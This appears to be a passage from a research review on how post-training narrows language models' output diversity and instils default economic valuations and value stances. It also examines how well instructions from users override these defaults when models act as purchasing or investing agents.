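Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both lines that used it. DPO caused about a third of the total loss in the Instruct line and very little in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The Think models learned from examples written by only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources. Their supervised stage started from the already narrowed Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends heavily on the training that precedes it.

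The RL-Zero result also complicates the theory. These models had no KL penalty, so if Sinha and colleagues are right that collapse is inevitable, reward maximization alone should have narrowed them severely. But they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Training may have ended long before collapse could occur. The loss also depended on what was rewarded. A version trained on code kept 88%, while one trained on following instructions kept 99%. The models were also much less capable than the finished Think model, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems compared with its 93%.

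Answers can share wording or subject matter and still express opposing views. On questions about contested values, the Think line's answers lost 78% of their diversity of meaning. But when a classifier checked the answers for contradictions, the Think model's still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several real viewpoints or confusion.

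The researchers also switched off the Think models' reasoning to see whether its format caused the narrowing. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32 percentage points on some tasks, but diversity barely changed. They conclude that training had built the narrowing into the models' weights.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. In the literature that Karouzos and colleagues review, Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute the steepest loss in storytelling to DPO, O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, and Dang and colleagues attribute the loss in reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. These findings need not conflict, since the studies used different tasks and training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow outputs. Depending on the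 model and dataset, a model's outputs can be more or less varied than those of the people it imitates, and fine-tuning can move them toward the human level in either case. The same paper cites evidence that preference optimization reduces diversity.

Both stages can therefore narrow outputs. Supervised fine-tuning copies the variety in its examples, so it narrows a model when the examples are narrow. Preference tuning can narrow a model even when annotators' preferences are diverse, because β amplifies majority preferences. The Olmo 3 results show that this amplification isn't always the larger effect, which is evidence against the claim that preference tuning alone causes the narrowing, at least for text.

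### Lost variety or fewer mistakes

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that the apparent loss of diversity after tuning comes largely from removing irrelevant and unhelpful material and combining information. A tuned model's longer answer may cover what several base-model answers covered separately. For example, if a base model recommends a different seat on each of three runs and a tuned model describes all three seats every time, the tuned model's answers are more alike, but each user learns more.

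This defense is weaker for agents that act, because an agent buying a ticket has to choose one seat, while a chatbot can describe three. If the agent always chooses the same seat, describing the others doesn't help a buyer who wanted one of them.

To see how much of the lost diversity came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so removing mistakes explained little of the narrowing. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. They also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, which found that preference-tuned models produce more diversity among high-quality outputs than other models do, so most of the variety in a base model's answers may be in answers nobody would want.

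This method cannot be used directly on concert seats because no choice of seat is correct for everyone. Whether a purchase is a mistake depends on the principal. If the base model's agent for Ana sometimes buys a $190 seat, removing that variation is quality control, but removing the same purchase from the options of an agent whose principal would gladly pay $190 is a loss.

Tuned models can still produce some of the variety missing from their default outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when asked to choose at random among equally likely options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the distribution they failed to follow. The paper links this failure to post-training aimed at following instructions, without singling out preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues make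 use of the ability to describe a distribution by asking models for several responses and the probability of each, instead of one response at a time. This recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. In a simulation of people deciding how much to give to charity, the same request brought the spread of donations much closer to the human one.

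## The valuations models supply when instructions leave room

The buyer who asked for a seat "at a sensible price" left the agent to decide how much a better view was worth. A model might give a different figure for such requests each time, making its agents erratic but not alike. But if it gives much the same figure every time, its agents will apply that figure to every principal who leaves the matter open. Whether agents converge across the whole market then depends on how similar different models' figures are.

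### Twelve models and a choice of portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) looked for a default of this kind in twelve models' attitudes to financial risk. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and the standard deviation of that return, and the model had to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. The prompts gave no information about the investor's attitude to risk.

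Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. At the standard setting, the scores for the letters A and B determine the odds between them:

odds of A over B = exp(score of A − score of B)

Economists have used the same formula for human choices since Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. In McFadden's model, the utility of an option is a systematic part plus random noise, and people take the option with the highest total. The odds of choosing one option over another depend on the gap between their systematic parts. Buchanan and Foster therefore read the scores as utilities. Economists have to infer people's utilities from many choices, but the researchers could read the scores directly for the seven of the twelve models with public weights. For the other five, they estimated utilities from repeated answers.

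This equivalence holds for any model that picks tokens in the standard way, so it doesn't show that a model has coherent preferences. To find out whether the scores followed a consistent trade-off, Buchanan and Foster fitted them to the formula

utility = μ − r × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The coefficient r measures aversion to risk. (The paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) A model with an r of 0 would care only about the return, and one with a positive r would give up some return for less risk. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps of the seven open models.

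The last column of the table uses each estimate of r to calculate the return that a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% would need for the model to be indifferent between it and a safer portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. If r were 0, that return would be 5%.

| Developer | Model | r | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 8% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 8% |
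| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 8% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 9% |
| Google | Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 12% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 9% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 14% |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.007 | 11% |

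All twelve models are risk averse, but the estimates of their risk aversion differ by a factor of nearly four. Suppose a retired teacher and a young surgeon each ask an agent to pick a portfolio and say nothing about themselves. If both agents run on Qwen 3 8B, both will take the riskier portfolio when it returns 10%, but neither will if both run on Ministral. If one agent runs on each model, the teacher and the surgeon will get different portfolios.

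The table only partly supports Buchanan and Foster's description of the variation as a difference between AI labs. Their description implies that valuations converge among one vendor's customers and diverge between vendors. But GPT-4o has a much higher r than GPT-4o mini, and the r values of Meta's two models differ by almost a factor of two. Customers of one vendor therefore share a default only if the vendor serves them the same model.

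### Order, wording and irrelevant options

The models handled the economic content of the choices well. When one portfolio offered both a higher return and less risk, every model was more likely to choose it. Their rankings of three portfolios were rarely circular. The models were much worse at ignoring irrelevant details.

One such detail was the order of the options. When the two portfolios were identical, a consistent model would give each letter a probability of one half, but Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all the probability on one letter. The researchers removed this bias from their estimates by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, but a working agent usually sees only one order. Across the seven open models, position alone decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal estimated utility. It decided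 none of the choices in which one portfolio was plainly better.

Letting position settle a near tie in the model's default valuation could harm the principal, who may care a great deal which portfolio the agent picks.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others should have left the odds between those two unchanged. The average result on the researchers' index corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds for Gemma 4 and a change of about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model on this test. A seller who knew this could add an inferior product to the list to change how strongly an agent favored one of the other products over another.

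Rewording the question had the largest effect on the estimates of r. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences with a compact layout, Llama 3.1 8B's estimate fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0043. These two had looked the most cautious of the twelve models, but in the compact version Llama 3.1 8B was the least cautious of the seven open ones. The other five open models' estimates changed less, and Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Some of the fourfold range in the table therefore comes from the wording of one prompt.

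Reasoning before answering did not remove the default either. All four models tested this way remained risk averse, though r fell for two and rose for two. The direction of the default is therefore much more stable than its size. If two principals want the same thing but phrase their requests differently, their agents may act on different valuations.

### Tests from survey economics

Economists face a similar problem when they ask people what cleaner rivers are worth. They have no market price to check the answers against, so they test whether the answers have the properties a valuation should have. Alexander and Kling apply these tests to language models. Theoretical validity means that answers change as economic theory predicts. Support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and people should be willing to pay more when the policy delivers more or when their income is higher. Convergent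 validity means that different ways of measuring the same value agree.

Six models received a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve the water in return for a yearly tax over five years. The nine policies combined three kinds of improvement with three areas. The tax ran from $20 to $3,000 a year, and the household earned $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. Each model gave its advice ten times for every combination of policy, tax and income, for a total of 16,200 recommended votes.

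The tests are stricter when the model acts as an adviser. A survey respondent who offers less money for a larger improvement may have found the survey confusing, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers everything another policy does and more has made a mistake.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the price test. In the first round, which covered six of the policies at an income of $75,000, it voted yes all 600 times, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy covered a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it covered the household's own. They also failed a test of scope. In five of eight comparisons, they valued an improvement to the whole region below the same improvement to the local watershed, which is part of that region.

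Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. At a cost of $3,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and Terra voted yes 8% of the time. Yet for a household earning $75,000, valuations averaged about four times the human means for Sonnet 5 and about six times for Terra. For example, people in the original survey valued a one-level improvement in their local watershed at an average of $316 a year, while the estimate was $1,155 for Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for Terra.

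At a tax of $600, both models would usually tell the household to vote yes, although the tax is nearly twice the average person's valuation. At $1,400, Sonnet 5 would usually recommend voting no, while Terra would usually recommend voting yes. Both models' valuations are too high, but by different amounts. The theoretical tests can't detect this error, because a set of answers can be consistent with one another and still all be too high. The comparison with people is approximate because the human figures average over watersheds of different sizes.

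The newest models gave higher valuations for households with higher incomes. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, a 10% rise in income raised their valuations by roughly 10% to 22%, whereas studies of people usually find a rise of well under 10%. When given a household's income, these models therefore exaggerate the difference between richer and poorer households. But two families with the same income who care about rivers to very different degrees would still get the same advice if neither said how much they cared.

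Haiku's votes may not express a valuation at all. In an earlier round, the researchers asked it for the highest tax that a household earning $100,000 should accept. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet it voted yes at $3,000 for a household with less money. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before giving a figure. The ballot always listed "No" first, so a bias toward the second option could have produced the unbroken run of yes votes. Whatever the cause, an agent like this could report a sensible limit when asked for one and then accept an offer far above it.

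### Where the defaults come from

Both studies tested only models that had already been through post-training, so neither can show which training stage produced the defaults. No one has yet measured how much preference tuning contributes. The available evidence suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning account for the larger share, but much of it concerns opinions or reasoning biases, and little of it concerns prices.

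Training can change a model's default attitude to risk, as Buchanan and Foster showed by fine-tuning one model to two preset levels. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) had earlier found a large unintended change. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, they asked models how much of $10 they would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stakes of 30 chat models ranged from $0.71 to $10. They then fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Training on all three kinds cut its average stake from $6.98 to $1.82, and the resulting model remained the most cautious version even when the prompt told it to love risk.

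Training on the harmless examples alone, by contrast, clearly narrowed a valuation, the amount the model staked. That amount had varied widely before, but after this training it was exactly $5 in all 100 runs.

However, this result is weak evidence for blaming preference tuning as developers practice it. The dataset had only about 180 examples, and many of the harmless ones concerned danger. The researchers started with a version of Mistral that the company OpenPipe had already optimized, and they did not run RLHF on pooled judgments. The gamble is also a crude measure of risk aversion, because it gains nothing on average and a truly risk-averse investor would stake nothing.

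In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared base models with the finished versions their developers released. They used a 13-question test of risk tolerance from personal finance, on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 27.8 before post-training to 25.6 after it, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores count as average on the test's scale.

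Post-training changed the consistency of the models' choices more than their attitude to risk. The best utility formula fitted to choices between lotteries predicted 70% of the base Llama's choices and 94% of the post-trained version's. Post-training also made the models' default easier to override, at least with a blunt instruction to be bold or cautious. The gap between Llama's bold and cautious scores was about 10 points before post-training and 27 after it.

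This comparison measures supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together. The most direct evidence on the economic question still comes from one paper. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that preference tuning made no systematic difference to Olmo 3's risky choices. This result counts against the claim, but it comes from one model family.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the influence of pretraining on models' biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, then measured 32 biases, including loss aversion and a preference for guaranteed outcomes. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that fine-tuning was not the main source. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuned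 versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

The grouping was statistically clear but loose. On a measure of how well clusters separate, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the difference may not come from pretraining text alone. The experiment shows that biases can survive supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't include preference tuning, so it doesn't show how that later stage would affect them.

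In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested that later stage with opinions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and recorded at regular intervals whether the models' answers on each topic were supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning set these stances early, and different data produced different stances. On immigration, training on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama by 38 percentage points. Training on synthetic instructions raised it by only one point and made supportive answers more common.

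The researchers then ran three kinds of preference tuning on two popular public datasets and concluded that it changed the models' values little or not at all, although in their own results one method raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. The preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly differed in style and length while taking much the same position. A model likewise can't learn what a concert seat is worth from a pair of responses that recommend the same seat in different words.

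When Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose responses took opposite sides, DPO had a much larger effect. It raised support for immigration by 53 percentage points in a model that already leaned that way, but moved a model only part of the way toward a stance it rarely took. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF, barely moved the stances even with these pairs, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Preference tuning can therefore create a default, but the datasets they examined provided little training signal for one.

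Pretraining can also influence a model through preference tuning, because reward models start out as language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same human judgments. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

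The paper reports the same difference across ten leading reward models and traces it to the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. The difference also persisted in new reward models trained on identical data. If a developer tunes a model against one of these reward models, some of the apparent effect of human preferences will come from the reward model's pretraining text. Comparing the model before and after tuning would attribute all of it to preference tuning.

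Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers from two groups that disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning alone with four sequences that added DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), or both. On the questions covered in training, every sequence made the models side with the larger group more often than that group's share of the examples. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last. Supervised fine-tuning did this too, although in principle it should reproduce the mixture in its data. Asking the models to reason before they answered brought their answers much closer to the mixture.

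The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions the training had not covered, so a model could acquire a default on matters no annotator had judged.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove an existing lean from Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of opinions returned the model to neutral, however far it had leaned. DPO on an even mixture left the lean nearly unchanged, and it removed an extreme lean only when opposing opinions made up a clear majority of the examples. If valuations behave like opinions, a developer could collect balanced preference judgments and still release a model that kept the default from its earlier training.

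## Whether instructions can override a trained default

A default does Ana little harm if she can replace it by stating her $40 limit. When principals state what they want, training can erase the differences between them only if the model's default persists despite their instructions. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can produce such a default. They trained models to favor one side of a disagreement and then told them to take the other.

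### Training models to take one side

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural-value dimension. The six dimensions are individual versus group, acceptance of hierarchy, comfort with uncertainty, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint. For comfort with uncertainty, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

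For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept the other 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family.

The models took three tests at intervals during training. The neutral prompt contained the question without mentioning any view, to reveal the model's default answer. The steering prompt described one side as a principle and included an instruction to answer by it, even against the model's own recommendation. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for each side. The recognition prompt used the same description, but the model only had to identify which answer expressed the principle. To pass, it had to be right about both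 sides.

Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of the test questions and passed the recognition test on 76%. After three passes of supervised fine-tuning, it chose the trained side by default on every question, was steerable on 0.9% and passed the recognition test on 11%. When steering failed, the model gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. This is erasure, because two people with opposite values would have received the same choice.

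The effect spread to topics the training had not covered. On questions about work and family, the models took the trained side 99% of the time by default and were steerable on 1%. Steerability also fell faster when the researchers trained a model toward the side it had originally disfavored.

Written answers changed much less. The researchers removed the two options, let the models answer in their own words, and had another model rate each answer from 1 to 7. In the table, a default of 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. In the last column, 7 means the answer fully took the opposing side, as the prompt instructed. All figures are for Llama under supervised fine-tuning.

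| Training updates | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Default in written answers | Written answers when told to take the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

Most of the multiple-choice loss came in the first 48 updates. By then the default in written answers had also mostly shifted, but the models still took the opposing side in writing when told to. Even at the end, a model that would not pick the opposing option could still argue for it. Opposite instructions produced written answers rated 4.56 points apart before training and 3.71 points apart by the end. By this rough estimate, about four-fifths of the difference between principals survived in writing, while the same training erased it in the multiple-choice answers.

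The multiple-choice result is more worrying for an agent that buys things, because a purchase is a choice from a list. But the models had also trained on multiple-choice questions, so they may have learned a habit specific to that format.

The multiple-choice measure compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, so it is less reliable when a model gives both letters almost no probability, as three of the 12 final Llama models did. This did not cause the low steerability, which was also at most 0.9% in the six models that still put at least 80% of their probability on the letters.

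### Weaker penalties and divided annotators

DPO with a strong KL penalty made the default one-sided while avoiding most of the loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from a β of 2 (the strongest) down to 0.05, and the default became almost completely one-sided at all of them. Steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05. According to Slocum and colleagues, 0.05 is within the range developers usually choose.

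The RLHF results are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, they matched theory. As the penalty weakened, steerability fell faster and the share of default answers on the trained side rose, from 52% at a β of 0.2 to 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. In written answers, however, the loss of steerability depended on how long the models were trained. Models with a β of 0.1 ended up less steerable than those with a β of 0.001, scoring 4.31 against 5.38 on the seven-point scale.

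This may be because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, whereas the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF covers everything the model might write. The narrower penalty could not stop the model from drifting in other ways. At a β of 0.1, the final models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, compared with more than 90% before training. These runs provide little evidence about whether an ordinary KL penalty would protect steerability.

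The researchers also made the preference data less one-sided by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. When they reversed 25%, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question. At the weakest penalty, the default was as lopsided as under unanimous labels (93% versus 92%). When they reversed 45%, the gaps between scores almost vanished and the default fell to 70%.

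A model can therefore learn a strong default from data in which a quarter of the judgments favor the opposite answer. Those judgments were reversed at random, though. If the dissenting judgments had come with descriptions of the people who held them, a reward model could have learned which answers suit which people.

### "Can't" and "won't"

When a model fails to follow an instruction to answer from a particular view, the researchers call it a "can't" failure if the model cannot identify the answer that fits that view, and a "won't" failure if it can but still doesn't give it. The steering and recognition prompts differ only in the task they set, so comparing a model's responses to the two shows which kind of failure occurred. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. On a smaller set, the models recognized the right answer but did not give it.

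The researchers then tried to repair the damage by training the final Llama models from supervised fine-tuning on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both sides. Recognition rose from 11% to 94%, and steerability rose from 0.9% to 95% even though this training included no steering prompts. The models still took the originally trained side by default on 90% of questions. The default held on at least 92% of questions in ten of the 12 models but weakened to 74% and 35% in the other two.

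Written answers also recovered, averaging 6.63 for following either instruction, compared with 6.28 for the untrained model. The 6.63 excludes malformed answers, which had become common in a few of the models. The repair improves steerability and mostly leaves the default unchanged, while the same paper's stance-distribution matching is a way to change the default.

Before any training, Llama was steerable on 88% of questions but passed the recognition test on only 76%. On at least 12% of questions, it therefore followed both instructions while failing to identify which answer matched which side. These figures from the paper fit poorly with the explanation that the models had forgotten what the opposing view was and that the repair reminded them.

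In a second experiment, the researchers repeated the supervised training with questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the majority positions of opposed groups, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, as the two sides. On the political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66%.

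A simpler explanation may lie in the training data. In the original training, the correct answer was always on the same side, so a model could learn to choose it without using the description of someone's values. In recognition training, the correct answer changed with the description. This may have taught the models to use the description again, and the similar wording of the two prompts would have helped the effect carry over, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. On this reading, training data protect steerability when the correct answer depends on the person described.

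Ordinary post-training data contain plenty of such cases, because people's prompts are full of instructions and annotators reward responses that follow them. This is the main reason not to treat the experiment as a description of deployed agents, and the researchers say it is not one. GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable after OpenAI's post-training, and the experiment's one-sided training then removed that ability. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, since supervised fine-tuning alone reduced steerability to almost nothing. It shows that a trained default can override an explicit instruction, but finding out whether this happens in practice would require testing released models.

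### Do released models follow instructions?

In most tests, instructions can override a trained default. For *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten released models dilemmas between pairs of values, such as security and personal freedom in the case of a surveillance program. Each model answered once with no role, once as a person who favors one value and once as a person who favors the other. GPT-4o then rated how strongly each answer expressed a given value.

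Ten models and ten values gave 100 combinations. In 93 of them, the answer expressed the value most strongly in the role that favored it, less with no role, and least in the opposing role. Four of the remaining seven were ties and three were small reversals.

The researchers also told two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to let a single value govern all their decisions. Each of the ten values became the model's top priority when the researchers named it, even power and pleasure, which both models had ranked ninth or tenth by default.

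Some traces of the default remained. Switching roles moved the score for power by 3.20 points on a six-point scale but the score for security by only 1.58, and on average the models still expressed security fairly strongly when arguing against it. Their attitude to power remained slightly negative even when a prompt invited them to discuss its benefits. A principal who cares little for security might therefore get an agent that gives it less weight than it would by default, but still too much.

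In a small comparison in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Both versions expressed each value most strongly in the role that favored it and least in the opposing role. The base model could already take on a perspective, and post-training did not remove that ability.

Post-training did strengthen some of the model's leanings. When the prompt invited criticism of a value, the model's attitude to power fell from −0.67 before tuning to −1.35 after, on a scale from −2 to 2, while its attitude to universalism, or concern for all people and nature, rose from 0.15 to 0.58. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Dierking and colleagues' training, because the leanings grew stronger while the model still responded to roles.

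The researchers call the comparison exploratory, and it covers only one pair of models. It also treats all of post-training as a single step, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. Checking for the correct order is also a weak test, because compression would preserve the order.

### Measuring how much of an instruction gets through

Abels and colleagues measured how far instructions move agents, by giving them known preferences and estimating from their decisions which preferences they acted on. They describe an agent's goals with a formula, which, apart from a constant that sets the scale, is

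utility = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × money gap + e × environmental outcome

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1. A negative q means the agent likes inequality.

The researchers wrote 24 profiles in ordinary language, without numbers. Some put all the weight on one goal, while others divided it equally between two or three. Three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, then played three games with a partner whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In the first, each contribution to a fund returned more than its value to the pair but less than its value to the contributor. In the second, players risked losing their money if they together contributed too little. In the third, they drew on a shared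 resource that could collapse.

An agent can also make a choice that doesn't fit its goals because it plans badly, repeats its last move or picks at random. The researchers therefore estimated these tendencies together with the weights. Otherwise, an agent that failed to plan ahead could seem not to care about the resource's future.

The intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Agents without a profile gave almost no weight to the partner's money in any game, but instructions overrode this strong default. The partner's estimated share of the money weight averaged 0.93 when the profile assigned all of it to the partner and 0.05 when it assigned none.

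Moderate preferences came through less well. The table shows the average weight on money that the agents' play implied.

| Intended weight on money | Estimated weight in the games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.98 |

The transmission slope is about 0.9 between the extreme profiles, but only 0.08 between weights on money of one-third and one-half. A principal who cares equally about money and two other things might therefore get an agent that treats money almost the same way as the agent of a principal who cares equally about money and one other thing. The correlations are high despite this because the extreme profiles dominate them.

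The averages in the middle rows combine profiles that differ in other respects, so they do not prove that agents with any two particular profiles behaved alike. The descriptions were also verbal, so a model has to infer the weight implied by a phrase such as "equally important". Imprecise language could cause this kind of compression, and a human assistant might show it too.

Instructions appeared less effective in the shared-resource game. Agents told to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.42 in that game, compared with 0.88 in the first game and 0.99 in the second. Agents without a profile put almost no weight on the environment in the shared-resource game, so the default may have pulled the instructed agents back toward money. However, restraint in that game can also raise a player's own earnings, which makes environmental and financial motives harder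 to tell apart.

The departures from the profiles were at least partly real. Using the estimated weights instead of the intended ones improved predictions of held-out choices. But the study used only one wording of each profile and had no base models for comparison, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the departures.

### When agents exaggerate

Instructions can also have too much effect. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user who relied on them for every decision. The 240 pairs of rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, the loan of a smartphone, and access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails. The researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar affected a model's choices, then divided the first effect by the second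 to get the model's willingness to pay for the feature.

Some prompts described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Others described a business traveler whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The table gives willingness to pay for club access in Hong Kong dollars. The last row comes from an earlier study of hotel guests, with leisure travelers in the student column.

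| | No information | Student | Business traveler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | Always chose the cheapest room | 92,562 |
| Hotel guests | 437 | 411 | 513 |

Business guests valued the club at HK$102 more than leisure guests did. GPT-4o's valuations differed by over HK$12,500 depending on which of the two guest types was described to it. The brief descriptions greatly widened the difference between the groups instead of flattening it.

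Room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no two rooms differed by more than HK$1,600. Willingness-to-pay figures far above that difference show only that price had almost no effect on the choice, and they should not be read as literal amounts. The people described were also more extreme than the guests in the earlier study. Ignoring price is a fair reading of the instruction if a company pays for everything, and so is booking the cheapest room for someone who wants to spend as little as possible.

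The agents distinguish students from executives far more sharply than the guests' valuations warrant, but they hardly distinguish one student from another. Suppose two students ask to travel cheaply, but one would pay HK$100 more for a booking she can cancel. Gemini would buy the cheapest room for both. Llama and GPT-4o took the cheaper room in more than 95% of the student's choices, so they would usually do the same. A study that compared only the two groups would report a transmission slope far above 1 and miss the loss of differences among students.

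More information sometimes helped. When Reusens and colleagues added three past choices of the cheaper room to the student description, Llama's valuation of the club rose from −190 to 181, and all its valuations became positive. For the business traveler, adding three past choices of the more expensive room shifted Gemini's valuations too far to make sense. Its choices began to favor higher prices in themselves, apparently because it treated price as a sign of comfort.

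### Stated and implied preferences

Past choices on their own had less predictable effects than descriptions. Three expensive choices raised the models' valuations of club access to between 6 and 10 times the level with no information, and three cheap ones lowered them. A single, clear example of a user choosing the cheaper room should also have lowered valuations, because it revealed a preference for saving money. It did lower Llama's and Gemini's valuations of every feature, but it raised GPT-4o's valuations of all but the minibar.

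An earlier study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), also compared telling a model what to prefer with showing it examples. It gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two good things, such as truth and loyalty. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and has to decide whether to keep his secret. The researchers recorded each model's choice, then asked for the opposite preference, either by stating it outright (for example, that loyalty matters more than truth) or by showing the model other dilemmas in which someone had consistently chosen that way.

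The five most responsive models reversed their original choice in 71% to 85% of cases when the prompt stated the preference, but no model did so in more than 44% of cases when examples only implied it. One example had little effect, and five worked much better. Llama 3 70B reversed 12% of its choices after one example and 41% after five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 14% after one example to a best result of 44%. Ten examples were barely better than five for most models, and worse for Qwen2 72B.

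Yuan and colleagues also found that a strong default can be easy to override. The models favored truth over loyalty in 93% of the dilemmas where they had a consistent view, yet they followed a stated preference for loyalty almost every time. They favored the community over the individual in 72% of such dilemmas, but followed a stated preference between those two values only about 60% of the time.

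These models are old, and newer ones seem to learn more from examples. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted people slightly better from their past choices than from their written instructions. But the tasks differ, and lottery choices may be easier to generalize from than moral dilemmas, so comparing the two results does not show how much models have improved.

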